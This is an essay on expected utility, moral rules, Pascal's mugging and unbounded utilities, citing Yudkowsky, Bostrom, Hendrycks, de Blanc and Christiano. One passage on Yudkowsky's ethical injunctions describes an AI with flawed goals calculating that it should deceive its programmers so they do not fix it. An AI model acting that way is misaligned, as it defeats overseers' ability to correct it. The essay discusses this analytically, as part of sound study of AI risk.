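Suppose that 100 times in her career, she judges that a lie would do more good than harm. She is right 20 times, and each of those lies would do 10 units of good. The other 80 times, she has misjudged the benefits or the risk of discovery, and each lie would do 10 units of harm. She cannot tell the two kinds of occasion apart. Lying every time would produce a total of 20 × 10 − 80 × 10 = −600, compared with 0 if she never lies. Someone who could pick out the 20 good occasions would gain 200 by lying only then, so the case for a rule against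 lying depends on how bad she is at spotting exceptions.

An expected utility calculation that takes her record into account also counts against the lie on any single occasion, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. She gets a positive number only if she treats her judgment that the lie is beneficial as proof that it is. Much of what people fear from naive utilitarians is therefore bad expected utility reasoning.

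This defence of rules fails when the stakes are high enough. If a successful lie would do 50 units of good, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she should lie. The 50 is also her own estimate, and she should lower it because a person who fools herself about the odds can just as easily fool herself about the stakes. But some estimates will still be large enough after that reduction for the calculation to favour lying.

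### Yudkowsky on multiplying and on keeping rules

Yudkowsky argued for calculation first. In "Torture vs. Dust Specks" (October 2007), he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. That number is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than 7.6 trillion 3s. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, and later clarified that he meant the specks were worse.

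The argument in "Circular Altruism" (January 2008) starts by comparing one person tortured for 50 years with a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros) each tortured for one second less. The second is surely worse. Making the suffering slightly milder again and multiplying the number of victims by another googol is worse still. After enough steps, the suffering has shrunk to a dust speck, and the number of victims is still far below 3↑↑↑3. Someone who agrees at every step but insists that the torture is worse than the specks has circular preferences.

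A critic has to reject at least one step in the series, and so hold that a barely perceptible reduction in suffering at that step matters more than multiplying the victims by a googol. This position is uncomfortable but consistent. It follows, for example, if the badness of many small harms levels off as the number of victims grows.

In a more practical example from the same post, a rescuer can save 400 people for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people choose to gamble. Yudkowsky recommends the gamble under both descriptions because it saves 450 people on average. The reversal is good evidence that people's first reactions depend on wording, but it doesn't count against someone who takes the certain 400 both times.

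In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (October 2008), Yudkowsky defends following rules on what he considers consequentialist grounds. He argues that ancestors who sincerely believed everyone would be better off with them in charge, and who then enjoyed the benefits of power, tended to leave more descendants. People today may therefore feel certain that breaking a rule serves the common good when it mostly serves themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that humans should not reason that the end justifies the means, because the consequences are awful when they do.

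The post applies it to a familiar puzzle in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky refuses to say that he should kill, arguing that a human being can never have the certainty stipulated in the puzzle. He accepts that killing the one would be right among artificial minds with no tendency to be corrupted by power. He therefore keeps the same standard but objects to people applying it directly.

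"Ethical Injunctions", from the same month, recommends rules to keep even when breaking them seems right. One is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that the murder is justified. Yudkowsky then describes a hard case from 1944, when Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman caught them but let them stay, believing they were hiding from the Gestapo. They did not warn him, and eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn them.

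He found the rules useful for machines too. If programmers make a mistake in an unfinished AI's goals, the AI may correctly calculate that deceiving them would serve those goals, since they would otherwise fix the mistake. But an AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers probably has the wrong goals, so a built-in rule against deception is most useful when the AI calculates that it should deceive them.

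The two sets of posts are compatible if they apply to different choices. The rescuer who gambles on saving 500 people doesn't lie to or betray anyone, so no rule forbids multiplying. The dust-speck question is about which outcome is worse, and human corruptibility doesn't affect the answer. A real person who had reasoned their way to torturing someone would be in the situation the later posts warn about. A reader who remembered only the instruction to multiply would miss this restriction.

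### The bet Cowen put to Bankman-Fried

In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Bankman-Fried said that a follower of Bentham should be neutral about risks to total welfare, meaning that utility should be linear in welfare. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would play and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first asked how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but he was willing to play if the game was purely hypothetical. *The train to crazy town*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits a version of this bet to the philosopher Thomas Hurka.

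If the present world has a value of 1 and an empty world has a value of 0, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | about 0.12% | 1,024 | about 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 7.2 |

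Someone who maximises expected total welfare never has a reason to stop playing, because one more round always has an expected value 2% higher than stopping. But a player who never stops loses everything with probability 1, so following the rule at every step is the worst possible plan.

Each round is attractive because utility is linear in the number of worlds. If utility were the square root of that number, the first round would be worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, and the player would keep the one existing world. Even a slight departure from linearity is enough to make the player refuse. If utility were the number of worlds raised to the power 0.97, the first round would be worth just under 1. Bounded utility would also stop the game eventually.

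Whether the player trusts the stated odds also matters, but only outside the hypothetical. With linear utility, she needs a better than 50% chance of winning. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the offer is a trick and the button destroys the world, her chance of winning falls from 51% to 0.98 × 0.51, or 49.98%, and she should refuse. Anyone who really received such an offer would think a trick far more likely than that, so a careful utilitarian would turn it down even with linear utility.

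But this protection depends on the prize being small. If winning multiplied the world by 10, a 10% chance of winning would justify playing, and the player would need to be about 80% sure of a trick before refusing. Surviving the first round would also weaken her doubts, because she would know that the button doesn't always destroy the world. Distrust is a good reason to reject Cowen's offer in practice, but it doesn't answer the hypothetical, in which the odds are assumed to be correct. Bankman-Fried based his answer to the hypothetical on linear utility alone.

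FTX collapsed eight months after the interview, and in November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fraud and the bet involve different faults. Nobody in Cowen's game breaks a promise or takes money that belongs to someone else. Following an ordinary rule against using customers' deposits would have prevented the fraud, whatever the shape of Bankman-Fried's utility function, but that rule doesn't apply to the choice of whether to press the button.

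*The train to crazy town* explains why Cowen thinks such cases are easy to construct. If option A is better than option B in every respect except perhaps welfare, and we keep adding welfare to B, then either B eventually becomes the better option, however bad it is otherwise, or each extra unit counts for less and less, so that B never catches up. People who value promises for their own sake face the same dilemma. The woman who gave her promise a utility of 100, and each stranger helped a utility of 1, would break it to help 101 strangers.

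The post's solution is to stop expecting a moral theory to compare every pair of options. Past some point, the extra welfare in B and the other goods in A may be incomparable, and people have to use judgement. This avoids both halves of the dilemma but requires giving up the completeness axiom. Someone who accepts this solution can still calculate when choosing between two malaria programmes.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

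Rules and self-distrust do less to answer an objection to the utilitarian standard itself. Hendrycks (2026) argues in the essay *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarianism at AI companies endangers humanity. He warns that utilitarians there imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

The theory does give grounds for concern. Total utilitarians count welfare equally whoever has it, so if AIs can have welfare, a future without humans might contain more welfare than one with them. Hendrycks had earlier compared a world of a billion humans with deeply fulfilled lives to one of a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living. If each human has 100 units of welfare and each AI has 0.01, the humans have 100 billion units in total and the AIs have a trillion, so a total utilitarian would judge the AI world ten times as good.

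People sympathetic to effective altruism responded to the essay in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter found the movement almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and argued that a utilitarian has reasons to want humans to stay in control, because AIs may be incapable of welfare, may suffer, or may fail to create a flourishing future. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1. A future in which AIs replace them has a 10% chance of being worth 10, a 5% chance of being worth −10, and otherwise contains no welfare. The AI future's expected value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so a utilitarian should protect humanity.

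If the 10 and −10 become 100 and −100, the expected value is 5 and the conclusion reverses. The better reply is that surviving humans could create happy AIs later, when they know more about what makes an AI happy. This would preserve most of the value without the extinction. Another commenter suggested that there must surely be a way to have such AIs without wiping out humanity. The reply is strong as long as little would be lost by waiting, but it would not persuade a utilitarian who expected humans never to create such AIs.

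The same commenter pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals would not pursue anyone's welfare, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to make AI safe first. Someone replied that an AI that aimed to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and still wipe out humans. That is close to the outcome Hendrycks fears, and a utilitarian could count it as a success.

Another complaint was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, just as slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial utilitarianism. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because slave owners were defending a power to harm others, while people who object to human extinction are objecting to being its victims. The participants offered only impressions of how common views in favour of human extinction are. The person who started the discussion praised the essay as well informed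 and accepted that some effective altruists sometimes think this way. Whether these beliefs affect decisions at AI companies is a factual question that philosophical arguments cannot settle. An employee who followed Yudkowsky's "Ethical Injunctions" would treat any conclusion in favour of human extinction as a sign of faulty reasoning.

Hendrycks proposes an alternative called eigenism, under which people should care more about others the more closely those others' information patterns resemble their own. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post that predates the September essay, objects that by Hendrycks's estimates a person matters to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does, so one enjoyable meal would outweigh feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative. The post adds that, because eigenism gives less weight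 to duplicates, killing everyone on Earth might not be bad if exact copies of them lived elsewhere. These are serious problems for eigenism, but Hendrycks's warning doesn't depend on it, because anyone who thinks it wrong to kill people to replace them with happier beings has a reason to share his concern.

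## Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging replaces the nearly even odds of Cowen's game with odds of almost nil, but the stakes are so large that maximising expected utility still seems to require taking the gamble. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people and kill them. The Matrix, in the film of that name, is a computer simulation that its inhabitants mistake for the real world, so the stranger is claiming that our universe is a program running in a larger universe and that he can use the computers there.

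### How a short description names a vast number

A single arrow stands for ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is a tower of three 3s, which equals 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3, the number in the dust-speck question, is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion 3s.

The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, appears in a sequence that starts with 3 and in which each later term is a tower of 3s whose height is the previous term. The second term is 3↑↑3, and the third is already 3↑↑↑3. The stranger's number is the term at position 3↑↑↑3.

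The known universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far too few to write out even 3↑↑↑3 in ordinary digits. But a few lines of code can define the arrows, and a computer with unlimited time and memory could compute the number. The Solomonoff prior depends only on the length of a program, so a hypothesis loses no probability for requiring an enormous computation, and adding another arrow barely lengthens the program.

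### The calculation

Suppose that five dollars could otherwise do as much good as saving a thousandth of a life, and that utility is proportional to the number of lives saved. Let N be the number of people under threat. Let d be the difference that paying makes to their chances, i.e. the probability that they die if the listener refuses minus the probability that they die if the listener pays. Paying then saves d × N lives on average, and an expected utility maximiser should pay whenever

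d × N > 0.001

The stranger's story is much more complicated than it sounds in English. A program that generated it would have to include the laws of the outer universe, the stranger's connection to it, and his reasons for wanting five dollars. If all this takes a billion bits, the program's weight is 2^(-1,000,000,000), or 1 divided by a number with about 300 million digits. Suppose d is about this size.

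A tower of only four 3s has about 3.6 trillion digits, and it still has about that many after being divided by a number with 300 million digits. A threat against that many people would therefore be more than enough to make the listener pay, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. Doubling the length of the program to two billion bits would make no practical difference.

Commenters on the post pointed out that the stranger can threaten to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, measured by the listener's own utility function, instead of deaths. This version avoids two possible objections, that deaths matter less as their number grows and that a simulation cannot contain so many different people. It works on anyone whose utility has no lower limit.

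### Yudkowsky's refusal to pay

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give five dollars to such a stranger. He was mainly worried about AI. A person would laugh at the threat and assume the stranger was after easy money. But an AI that used a workable approximation of Solomonoff's method would have no separate common sense to check its own code. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths could outweigh the fate of the Earth.

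Yudkowsky recognised that his refusal relied on some standard other than the Solomonoff prior, but he could not say what it was. He considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. This penalty would justify refusing the stranger, but he called it a hack and doubted that such hypotheses are less likely. Crudely simulating one human mind takes far less computation than running quantum physics for a whole universe, so someone who adopted the penalty might have to conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. He published the problem as unsolved and invited philosophers to work on it.

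Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains that the stranger was only an illustration. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis will encounter hypotheses with vast stakes even if no one threatens it, and its expected utilities may not have definite values. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves that, for one class of agents, they do not.

### Bostrom's dialogue

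*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the case into a short dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal declines because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly answers that a bigger promise is less credible, since the mugger probably doesn't have the 20,000 livres he would need to keep it.

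The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to provide any finite amount of utility. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in strict proportion to their number, without limit. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is 99 more than the money is worth to Pascal, so he hands over his wallet.

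This version depends on Pascal agreeing to a probability before he hears the promise. The mugger then only has to name a large enough reward. The argument needs neither arrow notation nor the Solomonoff prior.

Yudkowsky complained that the number in Bostrom's dialogue, 10¹⁸ days, was too small to show the problem he had in mind. The Solomonoff prior gives a 60-bit program a weight of less than 1 in 10¹⁸, and any realistic description of a magical mugger would be longer than 60 bits, so an agent with that prior could keep its wallet. An offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives would also fail if the mugger's story took many more than 332 bits. But an offer to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives would fail only if the story took more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky's original case is a problem for a formal method of assigning probabilities, while Bostrom's dialogue is a problem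 for people who choose them as Pascal did.

### Infinite payoffs and ordinary emergencies

Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager on God's existence, because they stand to gain infinite happiness and lose only something finite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, show that the infinite payoff creates two problems. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has the same expected utility as wagering. Infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be exactly as good as a dollar. No such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation, however slight, is better than the dollar.

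Neither difficulty affects the mugging. If Bostrom's Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over his wallet, he gains 49.5 days on average, compared with 99 if he simply hands it over. He also values one happy day the same as a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 10 quadrillion happy days, as continuity requires. So someone who dismisses Pascal's wager because infinite value makes no sense still needs an answer to the mugger.

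A Pascal's mugging involves a tiny probability as well as high stakes. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a dam will burst this week, and 50,000 people live below it. Without an evacuation, the expected death toll is 5,000, and no exotic hypothesis is involved. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted having coined the term, because people had begun to use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever the probability. Whether the case for reducing AI risk resembles the dam or the mugger depends on the probabilities.

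A tiny probability does not always make paying seem foolish. Hájek and Jackson discuss a warlord who has a medicine that could save millions of people. She will release the medicine if someone gives her their wallet and it snows in Los Angeles the following week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but handing over the wallet seems much more reasonable than paying the mugger. One difference is that we can use weather records to roughly estimate the chance of snow, but we have no comparable records of visitors from the Seventh Dimension.

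### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

A common objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven. Yudkowsky found this convincing against the wager, since the rewards are all infinite and it is easy to argue that they cancel. Many commenters made the same objection to the mugging. The stranger might kill the people because he gets the money, or spare them because he doesn't. Nobody worries about typing a random string of letters, although that might also kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people somewhere.

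With finite numbers, the two sides must balance exactly. Suppose the people die with probability 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if the listener refuses, and paying lowers this probability by one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The reduction d is then 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, and d × N is still enormous. The probabilities would have to agree to about as many decimal places as 3↑↑↑↑3 has digits. Even if they agreed before the stranger spoke, they would still agree afterward only if his words were exactly as likely from someone who would carry out the threat as from someone who would do the opposite.

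If the difference went the other way, the agent would keep its five dollars but would still behave absurdly. It would refuse to pay even if the money were certain to save everyone on Earth, because a tiny extra risk to 3↑↑↑↑3 people would outweigh eight billion lives.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give the best defence of cancellation. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a passer-by asks Pascal to consider a second mugger, who might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning down the first. They argue that for every possible fantastic reward for accepting, there is an equally likely and equally large one for declining. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention only to the rewards for accepting. Hiller and Hasan still take small probabilities into account when they don't cancel. For example, a car journey has a slight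 chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better.

They also argue that the mugger's request for a wallet is evidence against his claim to have such powers, since someone who had them would have little need for one. Suppose one person in a quadrillion has the powers, and such people are a thousand times less likely than others to ask for wallets. Then the chance that someone who asks for a wallet has the powers is about one in a quintillion.

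This is a good reason to doubt the mugger, but it lowers d without making it zero. Among the few beings who had the powers and asked for wallets, more might well keep their promises than do the reverse. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined that the mugger had made smaller threats before and had always kept his word. The mugger is still far more likely to have gone mad than to have gained magical powers, but his record makes exact symmetry harder to believe.

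Hiller and Hasan's passer-by says that Pascal has no reason to assign a higher value to either side, and admits that he should perhaps accept the offer if the sides are unequal. This may satisfy a person who cannot tell which side is larger. But having no reason to think that two quantities differ is not a reason to think they are equal. An AI that calculated a weight for each hypothesis would get a definite number for each side, and the totals would be very unlikely to match.

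### Whether the mugger is probably lying

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the calculation already accounts for that. Even with the probability of his story set at 1 divided by a number with 300 million digits, paying had the higher expected utility.

The listener could be even more confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends extreme confidence of this kind as the most promising way to justify refusing him. *Recklessness* means preferring an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite payoff to any sure good. The post concedes that extreme confidence won't eliminate every reckless gamble, and that evidence might later show that one's actions do have huge effects. Assigning the mugger's claim a probability of exactly zero would remove the problem, but then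 no evidence could ever change the listener's mind, even if the mugger began rearranging the planets.

No fixed probability above zero protects the listener, because the stranger can always threaten more people. If the listener assigns a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸, the stranger can threaten more than 10¹⁵ people. To be safe, the listener must assign a probability that falls at least as fast as the number of people rises.

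People do treat ordinary threats roughly this way. One commenter said he would worry if someone threatened to kill one person unless he paid $5,000, worry much less if the threat was to kill 1,000, and ignore a threat to kill a million. This is sensible because few criminals can kill a million people, but it doesn't mean that worse events are less likely in general. Another comment cites the nuclear physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill everyone.

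Hiller and Hasan show how hard it is to choose a suitable rule in advance. In their example, Pascal says that the probability of receiving x promised days of bliss is 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected payoff is therefore less than a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises. But the mugger then says that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. For a promise of 100 days, this raises the expected payoff to about 10²³ days. Pascal thinks there is only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that the mugger is serious about these colleagues, but that still leaves an expected payoff of more than 100,000 days.

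Pascal could switch to a probability that falls exponentially with x, and the mugger admits that the mathematics would work. But Pascal's only reason for switching is that he wants to keep his wallet, and a new story about the boss might force him to change the probability again. Later writers have looked for a principled reason to reduce such probabilities or ignore them altogether. One proposal is to reduce them by penalising hypotheses on which one person can affect a great many others.

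### Whether paying invites more muggers

A careful utilitarian might adopt a rule of never paying, much as the treasurer in the earlier example might adopt a rule against lying. Anyone known to pay would soon face more strangers making larger and larger threats. This is a good practical reason to refuse, and an expected utility calculation should include the cost of future muggings.

However, paying would still be the better choice even if it led to a series of muggings that killed all eight billion people on Earth, as long as d × N was more than eight billion. With N equal to 3↑↑↑↑3, it easily could be. The treasurer's rule had the same weakness.

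One commenter suggested that paying the mugger also risks a loss of comparable size, because an agent that gives its money to every false mugger might have none left when a real threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people comes along. This risk could make refusing the better choice. But the agent would then be comparing one tiny probability of a vast loss with another, and ordinary facts about money, crime and human lives would still not influence its decision.

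A reputation for refusing also doesn't help when there is no mugger to deter. Hájek and Jackson imagine picking a random person from the crowd in a stadium, someone who has made no threat. There is a tiny chance that this person would respond to the gift of a wallet with an immense reward, so perhaps one should offer it. There is also some chance that they would respond with many days of misery, and Hájek and Jackson find it hard to see how the calculation would turn out.

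### Paperclips instead of people

The mugging doesn't require concern for other people. The calculation in Bostrom's dialogue counts only extra happy days for Pascal himself. An egoist who cares only about her own happy days would hand over her wallet for the same reason, provided she values those days in proportion to their number.

The mugging doesn't require concern for anyone's welfare. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that meets an agent who claims to control the universe. The agent threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a tiny amount of resources. A probability of 10⁻¹² that the threat is genuine would be enough to make the machine give in. For example, if the resources would have made 1,000 paperclips, the machine should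 hand them over if the threat covers more than 10¹⁵ paperclips. The agent could instead promise 3↑↑↑↑3 new paperclips for the same resources, and the machine should accept at any probability that a billion-bit program could have.

Miller and colleagues suggest that such a machine might make itself immune by changing its utility function so that giving in no longer maximises utility. But it would have to use its original function to decide whether to make the change. A machine that could never give in would lose its paperclips if a threat were genuine, so tiny probabilities of vast losses might determine this decision too.

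A limit on utility would protect the machine. Suppose no number of paperclips could have more than a million times the utility of the 1,000 it would have to give up. At a probability of 10⁻¹², the promise would then have at most a millionth of the utility of those 1,000 paperclips, and the machine would refuse.

A limit can protect a total utilitarian in the same way. If total welfare W is scaled so that the present world has a value of 1, her decision-theoretic utility could be W/(W + 1). This utility always rises with welfare, so she ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does. But it is 0.5 now and can never reach 1. If the stranger offers to create 3↑↑↑↑3 happy people, her expected gain is less than 0.5 times a probability with 300 million zeros after the decimal point, so she keeps her five dollars.

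The mugging therefore arises from maximising expected utility when utility has no limit and the probabilities don't shrink as fast as the payoffs grow. It doesn't depend on the premises about welfare and about counting everyone equally, which are among the four that lead from expected utility to utilitarianism. Total utilitarians are vulnerable to it if they also make utility proportional to total welfare, as Bankman-Fried did when he told Cowen he was neutral about risk.

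## Why unbounded utilities break the rule

In Pascal's mugging, following the expected utility rule clearly means paying the stranger, odd as that is. But when utility has no limit, the rule can't guide choices about some gambles, because the sum it depends on has no finite value.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Nicolas Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, described the best-known example in 1713. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it first comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible ending adds one dollar to the average prize:

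½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows past every finite number. Someone who cares only about average winnings should therefore pay any price for a ticket, although half of all players win $2 and only one in 512 wins more than $1,000.

No real casino could pay the larger prizes. One with about $1 million could cover 20 flips, so a ticket would be worth about $20. That is a good reason not to pay much at a real casino, but the prizes could be years of life or numbers of people saved instead of money. The player then only has to think there is some chance that the larger prizes are possible.

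In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution in which utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Suppose the player has no other money, and $2 has a utility of 1, $4 has 2, $8 has 3, and so on. The ticket's expected utility is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2. That is the utility of $4, so she should pay no more than $4.

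Two centuries later, Karl Menger pointed out that the casino only has to offer bigger prizes. If it pays $4, $16, $256 and $65,536 for the first four endings, squaring the prize each time, the logarithmic utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each ending again adds 1 to the expected utility. The same method works against any unbounded utility function, because the casino can always find a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ for flip n. It fails only if utility is bounded, because if no prize has a utility above 100, no gamble has an expected utility above 100.

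If the ticket has infinite expected utility, then so does any option with even the slightest chance of leading to it, as in Pascal's wager. If a donor thinks that giving her money to a malaria charity and burning it each have a one in a trillion chance of leading to such a gamble in the far future, the rule assigns both infinite expected utility and so cannot rank the donation higher.

Infinity is also the wrong value for the ticket. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values money in strict proportion to its amount. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, but it always pays a finite sum. If she had something worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, trading it for the ticket would be certain to leave her worse off. Nothing she could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket, so inventing new infinite numbers won't supply a fair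 price.

If the gamble includes losses, its expected utility may be undefined. Suppose the player gains 2 units of utility if heads first comes up on the first flip, loses 4 if it first comes up on the second, gains 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected utility is then the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc showed that for some agents, every choice contains something similar to a St Petersburg ticket, even if nobody ever offers them one. The simpler of his proofs, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), concerns an agent that puts a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back, and assigns a utility to the result.

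The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations, and a program can take a description of any such environment and compute a positive lower bound on its probability. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition because its weights depend on program length. Second, the agent's utility is unbounded, and for any given number, a program can find an outcome whose utility is verifiably at least that large. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't tried does not converge.

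The proof starts by listing all computer programs in order. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. B grows so fast that no computable function is always larger. Suppose some computable function F were always larger than B. A programmer could then write a program that finds its own position p in the list, calculates F(p) and prints the answer. This program is one of the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption. With a small adjustment, the same argument shows that B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.

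De Blanc then turns each program that prints a number into an environment that fits the agent's observations so far and next produces an outcome with at least that much utility. The conversion is mechanical, so a computer can also calculate a floor for the probabilities of the environments built from the first n programs. Call this floor 1/q(n). Since q is computable, B(n) is larger than q(n) for infinitely many values of n. In each of these cases, there is an environment with a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n), so their product is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot settle on a finite value. (If utilities can be negative, the same holds for the size of the terms.)

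In his 2009 paper, de Blanc extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly, as AIXI does, and whose utility depends on everything they ever perceive. If utility is computably unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded below, it is undefined for every policy.

The environments in this proof give the agent the same perceptions whatever it does, so they appear in the sum for every policy. If an agent leaves them out when it compares two policies, the difference between the policies still has no finite value, because there are equally simple environments that give a vast payoff only to agents that take a particular first action, and others that reward a different one.

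De Blanc names four ways around the theorem. He suggests that the simplest may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees that the sum converges. AIXI avoids the problem because its utility function is bounded. The agent could also consider fewer environments. It could have an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that would print it, though it is hard to see why anyone would want that. Or its utility could depend on something other than its own perceptions, much as people care about their families and not just their perceptions of them. This last change is attractive for other reasons, but it only takes the agent outside the theorem and doesn't guarantee convergence.

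### Christiano's proof

De Blanc's theorems depend on how the agent assigns probabilities. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a short proof that does not. It doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive.

The proof starts with an endless list of outcomes, X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on. X₀ is the baseline, X₁ is better than X₀, and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before it. "More than twice as good" means that the agent prefers a coin flip between X₀ and X₂ to X₁ for certain, a flip between X₀ and X₄ to X₂ for certain, and so on. For someone who values years of life in proportion to their number, the first five outcomes could be 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 extra years.

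Now consider the following gamble:

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Suppose we replace each outcome in it with a coin flip that the agent likes better.

| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | X₀ | X₀ or X₁ |
| ¼ | X₁ | X₀ or X₂ |
| ⅛ | X₂ | X₀ or X₄ |
| 1/16 | X₄ | X₀ or X₈ |

Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than X∞. But its total chance of X₀ is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. Its chance of X₁ is half of ½, or ¼, its chance of X₂ is half of ¼, or ⅛, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in X∞, so the new gamble is X∞, and X∞ would have to be worse than itself.

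The proof relies on a dominance principle: if each part of a mixture is worse than the corresponding part of another mixture with the same probabilities, the first mixture is worse too. Ordinary expected utility reasoning implies this for mixtures with finitely many parts, but Christiano applies it to mixtures with infinitely many.

Someone could reject the principle by treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable. They would then have no preference for getting an extra dollar in every outcome of such a gamble, which Christiano finds unsatisfying. His second proof needs a weaker principle and applies to agents who think outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a gamble gives a gain of 1 with probability ½, a loss of 3 with probability ¼, a gain of 9 with probability ⅛, a loss of 27 with probability 1/16, and so on.

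If we pair each gain with the loss that follows it, the gain is twice as likely but the loss is three times as large. Every pair is worse than nothing, so the gamble is worse than nothing. If we instead set aside the initial gain of 1 and pair each loss with the gain that follows it, every pair is better than nothing. The initial gain is too, so the gamble is also better than nothing. This proof assumes only that a mixture is better than some fixed outcome if all its parts are, and worse if all its parts are worse. Christiano at first found it hard to think of a more fundamental principle to give up, though he later became more sympathetic to people who give this one up.

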